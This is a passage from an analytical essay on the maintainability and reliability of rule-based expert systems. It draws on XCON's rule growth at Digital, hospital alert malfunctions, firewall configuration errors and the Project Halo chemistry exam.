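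By December 1980 the program had about 850 rules. About 250 of the 350 new rules gave it new abilities, such as planning where cabinets should stand in the customer's room, and about 100 supplied missing knowledge. Most of this growth therefore came from new demands rather than from filling gaps. Nobody had planned for two of the new abilities, but the team added them with almost no change to the existing rules.

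For the next few years the figures are second-hand. KubeDojo's *The Rule-Based Fortune*, which summarises a 1984 retrospective by Judith Bachant and John McDermott, gives roughly 2,000 rules in 1982 and 3,300 in November 1983. Polit's *R1 And Beyond*, an edited 1983 talk, gives 2,500, which fits between them. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that there were 6,200 rules by 1987 and that about half changed every year. That is about 3,100 rules a year, or 12 every working day. New products presumably caused many of the changes, so this rate measures upkeep rather than error.

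### Accuracy as the system grew

In October and November 1979, Digital tested XCON on its 50 most recent orders. Six experts examined the results in batches of ten. They spent eight hours on the first order, two on the second and about one on each of the others. They found 12 mistakes, so at most 24% of the orders had one. Ten of the mistakes concerned details finer than human configurers usually worked out. After each batch, McDermott and an engineer at Digital corrected the faults and ran the failed orders again. The program then configured more than 300 further orders, and only nine of the results, about 3%, were unacceptable.

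XCON appeared to do worse when it was used more widely. Between May and December 1980, staff at Digital's assembly plants filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. The reports fell into five classes of roughly equal size: wrong component descriptions, wrong rules, missing rules, errors in the input data, and cases where XCON had been right. If each report concerned one problem, wrong or missing rules affected about 16% of orders and wrong component descriptions another 8%. People at Digital had expected at least 90% of orders to be configured correctly.

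McDermott's explanation was that XCON had processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders. His figures support this. In a sample of 20 orders, about a third of the rules were never used, so a test on 50 orders probably left some rules untested. The average order had also become more complex by the middle of 1980.

Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a teaching page, reports that by 1986 the system had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy and was saving Digital about $25 million a year. These figures deserve less weight than McDermott's counts, because we don't know who judged the orders or what the savings included. But Soloway and colleagues describe XCON's performance in 1987 as satisfactory. If both are right, XCON became more accurate between 1980 and 1986 while its rule base grew several times over. Even so, an error rate of 2–5% over 80,000 orders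 would mean 1,600 to 4,000 faulty configurations.

Growth may have done little harm to accuracy because people could spot errors without understanding the rules. At each plant, an employee checked XCON's diagrams, and technicians then built the computer. If a cable was too short, the technicians could report it without knowing which rule had chosen it. The effort of noticing faults therefore depended on the number of orders, just as it depended on the number of reports for Compton's pathologists. But to repair a fault, a maintainer had to find the rule responsible and change it without breaking something else.

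### Nineteen million pairs

McDermott had grouped XCON's rules in a way that kept most pairs from competing. If a maintainer had needed to consider every possible pair, XCON would soon have become unmanageable. Between April 1979 and 1987, the number of rules rose about 25-fold, but the number of possible pairs rose about 617-fold.

He divided the job into small subtasks, which he called *contexts*, such as assigning power supplies or distributing disk drives. Each rule includes its context among its conditions and can act only while that context is the most recent active one. A rule about power supplies therefore cannot compete with a rule about cables, whatever else is in working memory. Early in 1980 XCON had 772 rules, of which 106 only produced the printed output. The other 666 belonged to 84 contexts, about eight rules to each. Those 666 rules form 221,445 possible pairs, but with eight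 rules per context, only 2,352 pairs, or about 1%, share a context.

The last column below shows what would have happened if every context had stayed at eight rules as XCON grew.

| Date | Rules | All possible pairs | Pairs within contexts of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | 31,125 | 875 |
| September 1979 | 750 | 280,875 | 2,625 |
| June 1980 | 500 | 124,750 | 1,750 |
| December 1980 | 850 | 360,825 | 2,975 |
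| 1982 | 2,000 | 1,999,000 | 7,000 |
| November 1983 | 3,300 | 5,443,350 | 11,550 |
| 1987 | 6,200 | 19,216,900 | 21,700 |

If contexts stay the same size, the number of pairs grows only as fast as the number of rules. But some new rules belong in existing contexts. A new type of disk drive, for example, is likely to bring special cases for subtasks that already exist. If all 6,200 rules had gone into the original 84 contexts, each would have held about 74 rules, and there would have been about 226,000 pairs within contexts, ten times as many as in the table. The same number of rules can therefore be much easier or harder to maintain, depending on where engineers put them.

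Rules in different contexts can still affect one another through what they leave in working memory. If an early rule puts a box in the wrong cabinet, a later one may choose the wrong cable for it. XCON limited this by ordering its decisions so that each affected only later ones. A faulty cabling rule, for example, could not change where the boxes had been placed. McDermott found that changing a rule rarely had harmful side effects, and that those that did occur usually stayed within the rule's own context.

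The main exception was the job most like filling the five-slot cabinet. XCON had to fit circuit modules into boxes with limited space and power, while keeping the modules as close as possible to an ideal sequence. No rule could determine from the next module alone whether the rest would fit. XCON estimated the space it needed, tried the ideal sequence, and accepted a less ideal one if that failed. If the modules still did not fit, it added another box and began the subtask again. Starting again avoided the problem with Rule E in the cabinet example, which added a second cabinet but left the parts in the first one where they were. The part of the job that dealt with these boxes and modules used 256 rules, more than any other part.

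### How many people it took

In 1980 Digital set up a group of 12 to look after XCON. Besides the manager, three people collected component data, five maintained and extended the rules, and three worked on how the plants used the program. Each person who worked on the rules needed about three months to become proficient in OPS5. According to Polit, who worked at Digital, most members of the group were engineers with no expertise in AI, and they needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon to take over the upkeep. Digital later trained maintainers with a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system.

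In 1980, five people worked on about 850 rules. If the work grew in proportion to the number of rules, the later system's 6,200 rules would have needed about 36 people. If it grew with the number of possible pairs of rules, they would have needed about 266. At an assumed $100,000 a year each, 266 people would have cost nearly $27 million a year, which is more than XCON reportedly saved.

Digital kept XCON and paid for a successor, which suggests that upkeep grew more slowly than the number of pairs. The estimate is rough because the five people also built new features and the savings figure is second-hand. A count of XCON's maintainers in 1987 would be better evidence.

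The work did get harder, though. Soloway and colleagues report that XCON was becoming increasingly difficult to change, even though it still performed satisfactorily.

### RIME

Digital responded with a new rule language, RIME, and began writing XCON's successor in it. Contexts in the original program had kept rules apart, but each context was only a name, with no description. Its rules could assume certain facts about the half-finished configuration, which kept them short, but anyone who edited the rules had to know those facts. McDermott knew them because he had designed the program, but an engineer who joined the group years later would have had to reconstruct them.

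No one person could keep up with Digital's product knowledge either. According to the developers of PROSE, AT&T's configuration program, this was part of the reason the R1 project divided its rules into modules, so that each maintainer could specialise in part of the product range. Specialising reduces what each person has to know, but only if changes in one module seldom disrupt another. The clash over slot 5 could easily arise between an engineer who maintains the rules for tape drives and a colleague who maintains those for power supplies, if neither reads the other's rules.

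Digital was still writing the new version of XCON when Soloway and colleagues assessed RIME's potential to make the system easier to maintain. They could compare how the two versions were organised, but not how many hours each took to maintain over several years. Bachant, one of the three, worked at Digital and had helped to document the original system. Their assessment is therefore better evidence of what Digital thought was wrong with XCON than of whether RIME fixed it.

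In *Expert systems for configuration at Digital*, the company's own team later described a decade of lessons from building a set of configuration systems. Digital had evidently not given up on the approach despite the trouble with XCON.

Sutton was therefore wrong if he meant that a system cannot outgrow what one person can understand, because XCON went well past that point and kept working. If he meant what an organised team can understand between them, XCON is not a counterexample, because people were still finding and repairing its faults. That limit is also hard to test, since a company can always hire more people or divide the rules again. The record fits a gradual rise in the difficulty of each change better than a fixed maximum size. It also partly supports the engineers' view, because McDermott's contexts removed most of the possible conflicts between rules before anyone had to look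 for them.

### Knowledge that goes out of date

XCON's maintainers worked for the company that designed the products, but people who maintain a legal knowledge base have to follow changes made by legislators and courts. Bench-Capon and Coenen (1992), in *The maintenance of legal knowledge based systems*, point out that legislators amend and repeal laws at unpredictable intervals. They thought the resulting upkeep had limited the practical use of such systems.

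An expert system of any size can go out of date. A program with 50 rules about welfare benefits can become wrong overnight if a new act changes who qualifies. Size and structure affect how much work the correction takes. Suppose an act defines a child as anyone under 16, and an engineer has written "under 16" into 40 rules. If the age rises to 18, someone has to find and change all 40 without changing any rule where "under 16" comes from a different act. If the engineer had stored the definition once and referred to it by name, the change would take a single edit.

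Whether engineers do this depends on how well they study the subject before they write any rules. Bench-Capon, Coenen and colleagues complain in *Two Aspects of the Validation and Verification of Knowledge-Based Systems* that this study is often too shallow to capture the subject's real structure. The 1980 rewrite of XCON suggests that more study beforehand would not always be enough. McDermott's team found many of the simplifications only after they had collected most of the knowledge, and they had learned much of that knowledge from the program's mistakes.

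Outdated legal rules are also harder to notice than a faulty computer configuration. When XCON left out a part, the computer might not fit together or might not work. A legal program that applies last year's income limit still gives a plausible answer, and its user may have no reason to doubt it. Somebody therefore has to read new legislation and find the rules it affects, even if no user complains. For a small program that few people use, this could easily cost more than the program is worth, whereas Digital could spread the cost of XCON's upkeep over tens of thousands of expensive orders.

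### Reports from the owners

Nearly all the first-hand evidence about XCON comes from people who built it or worked for Digital. The first-hand evidence about COMPASS, a large expert system that helped the American telephone company GTE maintain its exchanges, also comes almost entirely from insiders. Prerau, Gunderson and colleagues (1990) report in *Maintainability techniques in developing large expert systems* that they "successfully implemented" several techniques to make COMPASS easier to maintain. This shows that GTE's engineers used the techniques, but not how much work that saved.

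Reports like these can still establish that something is possible. Digital's factories did rely on a program with thousands of hand-written rules, and an estimate of possible rule pairs doesn't change that. The admissions in these reports are also more convincing than the praise. McDermott had no obvious reason to exaggerate when he wrote that plants had filed problem reports on 40% of orders, and neither did Bachant when she and her co-authors wrote that XCON was becoming harder to change. The reported savings are less convincing, because a company that has worked on a system for years has a strong reason to count them generously.

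We cannot learn from owners' reports how often maintaining an expert system becomes too much for the people responsible for it. XCON has a long record because Digital found it worth maintaining. A firm that abandons an expert system after two years of rising costs has little reason to publish its maintenance figures, and the legal expert systems that nobody adopted have no such figures.

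## How well do people find faults in rules?

When XCON chose a cable that was too short, a technician could see the mistake. Many rule systems make mistakes that leave no such visible sign, but somebody still has to notice a fault before anyone can correct it. People may miss the fault, notice it but not find the rules responsible, or repair those rules and break something else.

Hospitals provide some of the best field evidence, because their patient-record systems apply large sets of hand-written rules every day. A typical rule checks a patient's record and shows a doctor or nurse an alert suggesting an action. *A study of diverse clinical decision support rule authoring environments and requirements* reports that knowledge engineers at Partners HealthCare, a group of hospitals, managed more than 7,000 such rules, slightly more than XCON had in 1987.

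### Alerts that nobody missed

Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, investigated four faults at Brigham and Women's Hospital, which belonged to the group. One of them affected a rule about amiodarone, a heart drug that can disturb the thyroid:

IF a patient has taken amiodarone for at least a year and has had no TSH test in the past year, THEN suggest a TSH test.

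In November 2009 the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the rule, which kept checking for 40. In February 2013 Adam Wright was demonstrating the system when the alert failed to appear for several test patients. The hospital fixed the rule the next day.

The fault had lasted more than three years, partly because its effects were gradual. Patients already taking the drug kept the old code in their records, so the alert still worked for them. New patients had to take the drug for a year before the rule could apply to them. The alert therefore appeared as often as usual for the first year, then slowly became less frequent as new patients replaced the old ones. Over the whole period it appeared 23,519 times, about 29% less often than expected.

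The team then graphed how often each of the hospital's 201 active alerts had appeared and looked for odd patterns. The table shows all four faults. The team estimated the number of missing or extra alerts by comparing the actual count with a projection from the periods when the alert was working. The number of patients affected is probably much lower, since one patient can set off the same alert several times.

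| Alert | What caused the fault | How long it lasted | Who noticed | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone | A new code for the drug | Over three years | A researcher giving a demonstration | 9,774 alerts missing |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | Two extra conditions, apparently added by accident | 850 days | Researchers looking at the graphs, after the alert had resumed | 176,708 alerts missing |
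| Reminders throughout the system | A software upgrade | A few days | Users, immediately | 859,182 extra alerts |
| Aspirin or a similar drug for heart patients | A failure in a separate drug-classification service | 19 days | Users, almost immediately | 69,592 extra alerts |

Users quickly noticed the extra alerts. After the upgrade, for example, the system suggested mammograms and Pap smears for a healthy two-month-old boy. But a doctor who sees no alert can't easily tell whether the patient doesn't need one or the rule has stopped working.

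Another hospital relied on an outside service to judge whether orders for scans were appropriate. For four days the service's results did not arrive, and nobody complained. The hospital discovered the fault because an automatic monitor reported that the number of alerts had fallen from more than 1,000 a day to zero. Such a monitor would probably also have detected the missing lead alerts, but it might have missed the slow decline in the amiodarone alerts.

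*Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) analysed 68 faults in alerts from 14 American healthcare organisations. Users reported 37 of the faults, and reviews of how often alerts appeared revealed 17. In 33 cases the alert appeared when it should not have, and in 18 it failed to appear when it should have. Missing alerts may be more common than these figures suggest, because the study could include only faults that had been discovered. It also left out most faults that testers had caught before release, so the five found by testing understate how useful testing is.

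The 2016 study included a survey of 29 chief medical information officers, the doctors who oversee hospital computer systems. Twenty-seven had experienced at least one malfunction, and 19 had at least one a year. None was totally confident that their hospital could prevent or detect every malfunction before it reached users, and 18 had little or no confidence. They answered a request sent to a professional mailing list, so they may not be typical.

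Even when users notice a fault, the people who could repair it may not hear about it. Wright and colleagues found that users at Brigham and Women's Hospital often knew about malfunctions that surprised the software developers and the managers responsible for patient safety.

Constant unwanted alerts may make missing ones harder to notice, and users might well be relieved if an unwanted alert stopped working. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) examined about 1,500 different alerts that interrupt users' work at the Mayo Clinic. Users dismissed or did not act on eleven of these alerts about 95% of the time they appeared, and those eleven accounted for nearly half of all the times users dismissed an alert or did not act on it.

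### From a wrong alert to its cause

The false alerts about aspirin lasted 19 days, although users complained almost at once. The rule itself was correct, so an engineer who read only the rule would have found nothing to fix. The alert was meant to appear only for heart patients who were not taking an antiplatelet drug such as aspirin, and the rule relied on a separate service to identify antiplatelets. After someone restarted the server, a database fault made the service classify no drugs as antiplatelets, so the system handled every heart patient as if they were not taking one.

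The researchers who investigated the missing lead alerts had a different problem because the hospital had kept poor records. Its knowledge engineers were supposed to log every change, but their log showed no change to this rule since 2006. The researchers then found a second log, which the software kept automatically. It listed several changes, but a fault in the logging software meant they couldn't work out the order or dates. They finally had to restore backup tapes from before and after the alert stopped.

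The tapes showed that someone had added conditions about the patient's sex and smoking status without specifying which values should count. The system treated both conditions as false, so the rule could never apply. Someone later removed them, and nobody recorded either change. The researchers never learned why the conditions had been added, but suspected that an engineer had meant to edit another rule.

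In April 2023, an alert at the Mayo Clinic began interrupting staff far more often. It warned that a patient was not under the right isolation precautions for an infection. Al Wahsh and colleagues asked a panel of more than 30 clinical and technical experts about the alert, but the panel was unfamiliar with it. A smaller technical group found no error in the alert's logic and no recent change to it.

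Interviews with clinical staff and managers suggested several explanations. The clinic had stopped requiring everyone to wear masks against COVID-19 around the time the alerts increased. The alert was originally for infection-control staff, but the clinic had later extended it to nurses, many of whom were new and did not consider the task part of their job. The researchers recommended showing it only to infection-control staff. They counted heavy overriding as a malfunction, so their definition covers more than rules that give wrong answers. But the case shows that a rule can become unsuitable without anyone editing it, and a tool that checks rules only against one another would not detect this.

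The causes in the 2018 collection were similarly varied. In 25 of the 68 cases, someone had designed or built the rule incorrectly. At one hospital, for example, an analyst had typed 10 instead of 16 as the minimum age for a chlamydia-screening alert. In another 16 cases, codes or values in patients' records had changed or new ones had appeared. Most of the rest came from software defects, failures in outside services, or mistakes in moving rules from a test system to the live one.

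*Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) later described nine faults that concerned only how patients take their medicines. For example, an alert about an inhaled drug may also appear for patients who use the same drug as a nasal spray. Someone who knows the subject could find a mistake like this by reading one rule carefully, if they thought of nasal sprays.

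### Repairs that break something else

In one of the 68 cases, several rules used the same list of codes to identify coronary artery disease. An engineer corrected the list for one rule without knowing that others used it, and one of those then malfunctioned. Storing a definition only once, as recommended in the legal example in the previous section, has this drawback.

The upgrade that produced more than 850,000 extra alerts also included a new command to stop variables in one part of the software from interfering with those in another. Programmers had added it to make the code easier to maintain, and they did not expect it to affect the reminders.

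The usual safeguard is *regression testing*, in which engineers retest the old rules after every change, much as MYCIN's builders reran their library of cases. Brigham and Women's had no such process, so if an engineer did edit the lead rule by mistake, the testers would have checked only the rule the engineer meant to change.

One case in 68 is a low proportion, but it probably doesn't apply to expert systems in general. Hospital alerts mostly work separately (a rule about lead tests doesn't affect a rule about thyroid tests), whereas XCON's rules often acted on what earlier ones had done. Hospitals may also attempt few repairs. In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, staff acknowledged that they had too many alerts, but seldom changed or retired existing ones. They also considered an alert successful if it worked as designed,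 so a badly designed rule could count as a success.

### Puzzles with a few rules

Experiments can show whether people understand rules when they are looking at them carefully. Many smart-home systems let users write IF-THEN rules for their own devices, a method called *trigger-action programming*. Here is a made-up example:

IF it starts to rain while the window is open, THEN close the window.

The rain starts at noon, when the window is closed. You open the window at one o'clock, and it keeps raining. Is the window open or closed at two?

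The window is open, because the rule acts only when the rain starts, and at noon the window was already closed. You probably wanted a rule that could be written "IF it is raining and the window is open, THEN close the window". This looks nearly the same as the first rule, but it responds to a state rather than an event.

Brackenbury and colleagues (2019), in *How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming*, tested how well people predict what trigger-action rules will do. They identified ten classes of bug, involving timing, the order of events, and users' mistaken expectations. In an online study, 153 participants saw a series of rules written by the researchers, half of which contained bugs. For most of the ten classes, participants found it harder to predict a rule's behaviour correctly when it contained a bug.

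Two rules may also conflict. If one locks a door when you leave home and another unlocks it at the same moment, you may wrongly believe that the door is locked. A later survey asked 447 people to spot patterns like this, correct errors and write general policies for their devices. Their success varied widely. In some scenarios more than 90% wrote a suitable policy, but in others nobody did. They did not always object to patterns that automatic tools flag as undesirable.

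This matters for the engineers' proposal that people should state constraints and let a computer check the rules. With AutoTap, for example, users describe how their devices should behave, and the system writes or repairs the rules. In its developers' study, novices made significantly fewer mistakes with AutoTap than when they wrote rules themselves. But the survey suggests that some constraints are too hard for ordinary users to express.

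A checker also cannot always detect when a rule differs from what the user meant. Palekar (2019) gives the example of someone who wants a rule to act if a light turns on after 6 p.m., but writes only "if the light turns on". This rule is logical, and another user might want it.

Even when people know that something is wrong and can see every statement involved, they may struggle to find the mistake. Consider a small made-up ontology for a pharmacy:

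1. No patient is a drug.
2. Anything that has a dose is a drug.
3. A low-risk item is anything whose doses are all below 10 milligrams.
4. Every low-risk item is a drug.

A reasoning program would conclude from these statements that no patient can exist. Try to find out why before reading on.

A patient cannot have a dose, because statement 2 would then make the patient a drug. In formal logic, if something has no doses, all its doses count as below 10 milligrams, because no dose breaks the condition. Statement 3 therefore makes every patient a low-risk item, and statement 4 makes every patient a drug, which contradicts statement 1. Statement 3 should read "any drug whose doses are all below 10 milligrams". The puzzle shows that even a small rule base can be confusing, though not how often people miss such mistakes.

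Experiments on predicting what rules do cannot show how well people repair them. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues describe *Helping Users Debug Trigger-Action Programs* as the first empirical study of how users debug trigger-action rules from start to finish.

Short tasks have other limits too. Participants asked to predict what a rule will do are already paying attention to it, while the doctors at Brigham and Women's had no reason to think about the amiodarone rule. A task with a handful of rules also cannot show how long finding the faulty one among thousands would take, or whether a repair will cause problems a year later. On the other hand, maintainers at a hospital or factory have training and experience that most participants in an online study lack.

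### Do larger rule sets hide more faults?

Unlike the hospital studies, Avishai Wool's research on firewalls compared rule bases of different sizes. Firewalls control the traffic between computer networks. A firewall rule might be "IF a message comes from outside and is addressed to the company's web server, THEN let it through."

Wool (2004), in *A Quantitative Study of Firewall Configuration Errors*, examined 37 rule sets from organisations that used the same brand of firewall. The smallest had five rules and the largest had 2,671. He looked for 12 types of error, such as allowing any kind of service to enter from outside, and measured the complexity of each rule set as

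RC = rules + objects + *i*(*i* − 1)/2

Here "objects" are the named machines and groups of machines that the rules can refer to, and *i* is the number of network connections on the firewall. The last term is the number of pairs of connections that traffic can pass between.

On average, a rule set with complexity RC contained about ln(RC) + 1.5 types of error, which is about six types at a complexity of 100 and more than eight at 1,000. All the rule sets with three or fewer types of error had a complexity below 100, but two others below 100 had at least six types.

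In *Trends in Firewall Configuration Errors*, Wool (2010) repeated the study with 84 rule sets from two manufacturers, 36 types of error and a new measure of complexity. The predicted number of error types rose from 6 at a complexity of 100 to 14 at 1,000 and 22 at 10,000. Wool (2006) had already offered an explanation in a mailing-list post: "we people just can't wrap our heads around the complexity of big firewall configs".

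But this pattern could arise even if the administrators of large firewalls were just as careful as those of small ones, because a larger rule set has more rules in which each type of error can occur. Wool recorded whether each type occurred in a rule set, not how many rules contained it. If every rule had a 1% chance of containing any particular type of error, a set of 10 rules would contain, on average, about 1.1 of the 12 types, while a set of 100 would contain about 7.6.

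The firewalls may also have been worse than average. They came from organisations that had paid for an audit or bought auditing software, and Wool was a founder of a company that sold it. He counted departures from standard security guidelines as errors without asking the administrators what they had intended, so some may have been deliberate. Age could matter as well as size. In the first study, firewalls that ran on Sun computers tended to have more errors, and Wool suggested they had longer histories and more administrators.

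Firewalls resemble expert systems in that people add IF-THEN rules over many years, the rules overlap, and the result often depends on their order. An administrator may write a rule for a named group of machines, assuming that all of them are inside the company's network. If the group also includes outside machines, the rule will have unintended effects, much as the shared list of heart-disease codes did.

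But firewall rules do not normally create new facts for other rules to use, so they do not usually form the chains of decisions that made XCON hard to change. They are also not meant to encode a specialist's judgement about uncertain cases. In these respects, a firewall should be easier to maintain than an expert system with the same number of rules.

Wool's results therefore suggest that larger rule sets contain more unnoticed faults, but not that people are worse at noticing each one. Many of these faults would be hard to notice in a rule set of any size. Employees will complain if a firewall blocks a service they need, but if it lets in a dangerous one, they may notice nothing until an attack. Users of the hospital alerts likewise reported extra alerts but overlooked missing ones.

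Finding the rules responsible for a fault probably gets harder as a system grows, since there are more places to look and fewer people who know each part. The Mayo Clinic panel, which did not recognise one alert out of about 1,500, fits this explanation. But the long searches at Brigham and Women's had more to do with missing records and outside services than with size. None of these studies measured how search time changes with size, or whether repairs to larger rule sets cause more damage.

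The hospital evidence supports Sutton's view that systems become unreliable when they depend on people to find their mistakes. It gives less support to his claim that size causes the problem. The amiodarone alert failed because of one rule and one outdated code, which could also have happened in a system with only ten rules.

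## Does more knowledge make a system less brittle?

Lenat expected larger systems to be less brittle. If he was right, a program with broad general knowledge should cope better with questions its builders did not foresee. Sutton's argument implies that the extra knowledge will introduce new faults, because nobody can check it all.

Testing these predictions requires questions that the builders have never seen and graders who did not build the system. Project Halo provided both in the early 2000s. Paul Allen's company Vulcan hoped eventually to create a "Digital Aristotle" that could teach science and help researchers. The project began with a six-month pilot to find out what existing technology could do.

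### Seventy pages of chemistry

Vulcan gave three teams about the same funding. Cycorp used part of Cyc. SRI International, a research institute in California, worked with the University of Texas at Austin and Boeing, and started from a much smaller library of general concepts. Ontoprise, a German company, started from scratch.

Each team had four months to turn 70 pages of a college chemistry textbook into formal rules and facts. The pages covered reactions in water, chemical equilibrium and calculations with chemical formulas. Vulcan chose this material partly because it was fairly self-contained and did not require a program to interpret diagrams or reason about uncertainty.

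The exam imitated the Advanced Placement (AP) test, which American high-school students take to earn college credit. Vulcan gave the teams 50 sample questions, but released the real exam only after it had locked their systems on its own servers. Of the 100 exam questions, 50 were multiple choice, 25 mostly required calculations or short essays, and 25 were "free-form" questions that went somewhat beyond the syllabus and sometimes required a little common sense.

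The teams had two weeks to translate the questions into their systems' formal languages, so the programs did not have to read English. A committee checked that the translations neither added nor omitted information.

Barker, Chaudhri and colleagues (2004), in *A Question-Answering System for AP Chemistry*, show how SRI's program worked out what happens when someone mixes nickel nitrate with sodium hydroxide:

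1. Both substances are ionic compounds, meaning that they consist of positively and negatively charged parts. The program therefore classified the reaction as one in which two compounds swap partners.
2. Swapping the partners gives nickel hydroxide and sodium nitrate.
3. According to a table from the textbook, nickel hydroxide does not dissolve in water.
4. The program concluded that nickel hydroxide would settle out as a solid, which was the right answer.

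Nobody had written a rule for this question. The program combined definitions and laws that its builders had entered separately, as it had to do for many of the other questions.

### The scores

Three chemistry professors graded the exam independently. They divided it into 168 parts and gave each part up to one point for the answer and up to one for the explanation. Barker and colleagues report these average scores:

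| Team | Where it started | Correct answers | Explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRI, Texas and Boeing | A library of general concepts | 49% | 36% |
| Ontoprise | From scratch | 44% | 32% |
| Cycorp | Part of Cyc | 37% | 24% |

SRI's score for correct answers was roughly equivalent to a 3 on the AP scale of 1 to 5, slightly above the average student's 2.82 and enough for credit at some good universities. The comparison is approximate because the exam covered a small part of the AP syllabus and did not use AP questions.

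The work cost about $10,000 a page, or $700,000 for each team. The textbook has more than 650 pages, so at that rate encoding the whole book would have cost over $6.5 million.

A builder's own tests can be misleading. After Ontoprise's engineers had encoded the textbook, their system could handle about 30% of Vulcan's sample questions. They refined it until it could handle about 70%, but it scored only 44% on the exam. Some of the drop may be due to harder questions and stricter marking, but the sample results still overstated how well the system would do on the exam.

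### What Cyc's extra knowledge added

Cycorp came last, although its knowledge base was about 100 times larger than either of its rivals'. The knowledge base contained roughly 15,000 concepts, of which only 1,000 were new. SRI did markedly better than Cycorp on the free-form questions, where the organisers had expected general knowledge to help most. The teams could not show any measurable benefit from Cyc's additional knowledge.

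This counts against Lenat's prediction, but less than the ranking suggests, because Cycorp lost many of its points through the way its program answered multiple-choice questions. When the program could not prove any answer right, it tried to rule out the wrong ones, and sometimes returned several letters, which the graders gave no credit for. Cycorp scored slightly above 50% on these questions, while the other two teams scored about 70%. If Cycorp had also scored 70%, its total would have risen to about 42 or 43%, close to Ontoprise's. Cycorp did slightly better than both rivals on the questions that required calculations or short essays.

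SRI also had help from four chemists, who condensed the 70 pages into a 35-page summary for the engineers. The other two teams used only knowledge engineers, and later said they would use chemists if they did it again. We therefore can't tell how much of SRI's lead came from its general library and how much from the chemists. Barker and colleagues estimate that the library supplied only 10 to 20% of the final chemistry knowledge base.

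Cyc had few chances to use its everyday knowledge on the exam, because few questions about acids depend on knowing what doctors, patients or statues are. People also interpreted the English questions for the programs, a task where common sense might have helped a great deal.

Cyc's size did have drawbacks. After the teams had improved their programs and run the exam again, Ontoprise's program finished in 9 minutes and SRI's in under 40, while Cycorp's took about 27 hours. Cyc's larger knowledge base explains some of the difference. Cyc could also explain every step of its reasoning in English, however trivial, and some of its explanations ran to more than 16 pages. The graders seldom found mistakes in them, but complained that the important chemistry was hard to find.

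### Where the points went

Before the exam, Vulcan and the teams drew up a list of ways in which a system could fail. Afterwards they tried to assign every lost point to a cause, though the list turned out to be too coarse and imprecise in places. The main causes fall into four groups:

| Cause | What went wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | The base lacked something the question required | Gaps in what the systems knew about net ionic equations, which show only the particles that change in a reaction |
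| Wrong modelling | An engineer entered something false or assumed too much | SRI's engineers stated that only positively charged ions can be Lewis acids (substances that accept a pair of electrons) |
| Inference | The base held the relevant facts, but the program had no way to use them | SRI's program could not explain how the 3 in HNO₃ differs from the 3 in 3HNO₃ |
| Poor explanation | The answer was right, but the explanation was unclear, too long or too shallow | SRI's program looked up a constant instead of explaining how to derive it |

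Barker and colleagues describe the causes of SRI's failures but don't say how many points SRI lost to each one. They also group missing knowledge with engineers' errors, as mistakes in modelling the subject. But we can use the scores to estimate how many points SRI lost to poor explanation.

SRI's program lost 86.5 of the 168 points for correct answers and 107 of the 168 for explanations. The graders rarely gave points for explaining a wrong answer, so about 86.5 of the lost explanation points were probably lost on questions the program answered wrongly or not at all. That leaves about 20 points lost by explaining right answers badly. The same calculation gives about 20 points for Ontoprise and 22 for Cycorp. Roughly 90% of the points SRI lost therefore came from wrong or missing answers, which could be due to missing knowledge, wrong modelling or inference.

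Barker and colleagues blame many of the modelling errors on engineers who did not know much chemistry. A good example is the statement about Lewis acids, which any chemist would know was false, since boron trifluoride is a Lewis acid and has no charge. Yet the statement survived four months of work by a team that included chemists and ran a large set of test cases every day. Sutton's argument does not explain this mistake, because the knowledge base had a few hundred concepts and relations and was small enough for its builders to read.

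A different mistake came from the engineers' assumption that any question asking for an ionic equation would be about chemicals in solution. That is usually true, but one exam question was about a chemical heated to 300°C. The program had no way to detect that the assumption didn't apply, which is the kind of brittleness that concerned McCarthy and Lenat. Knowing more chemistry might have helped, but it is less clear that everyday common sense would have.

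### An acid with a pH above 7

All three systems failed badly on a question about phenol, a very weak acid. They had to give the pH of an extremely dilute solution of phenol in water, state whether the result was acceptable and, if not, suggest what might have gone wrong. A solution is acidic if its pH is below 7 and alkaline if its pH is above 7.

The question gives the strength of the acid as Ka = 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ and its concentration as 10⁻⁵ moles per litre. The usual shortcut for a weak acid estimates the concentration of hydrogen ions, which make a solution acidic, as

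√(Ka × concentration) = √(1.3 × 10⁻¹⁵) ≈ 3.6 × 10⁻⁸.

The pH is minus the logarithm of this number, or about 7.4. So the shortcut implies that adding an acid has made pure water alkaline, which is impossible.

The shortcut fails because it assumes that all the hydrogen ions come from the phenol. Pure water already contains 10⁻⁷ moles of them per litre, nearly three times as many as the shortcut predicts for the whole solution. If we allow for the water, the estimate becomes

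√(1.3 × 10⁻¹⁵ + 10⁻¹⁴) ≈ 1.06 × 10⁻⁷,

which gives a pH of about 6.97. The solution is very slightly acidic, as it should be.

A student can get full marks by noticing that a pH of 7.4 is absurd and then remembering what the shortcut leaves out. To do the same, a program would need to know that an acid cannot make water alkaline, check its answer against that fact, and have some record of what its method assumes. *Intelligent, Knowledgeable Systems*, from the UT-Austin Knowledge Systems Group, describes the programs' inability to reflect on their own reasoning as one of their most intriguing shortcomings.

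Lenat could say that the programs lacked a relevant piece of knowledge, Sutton could say that they lacked a way to check their answers, and both would be partly right. A single rule that rejects any acid with a pH above 7 would catch the error but would not explain it or supply the right answer. Cyc's thousands of general concepts did not help to catch, explain or correct the error.

### Reusing old knowledge

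DARPA had already tested another part of Lenat's case, that existing knowledge makes new systems easier to build. In 1997 it started High Performance Knowledge Bases, a programme to develop ways to build knowledge bases of 100,000 to a million statements within months. Teams were to select and adapt material from shared libraries, then use it to answer questions about international crises and battlefields. Evaluators measured how complete and correct the knowledge bases were, how long they took to build and how easily the teams could change them.

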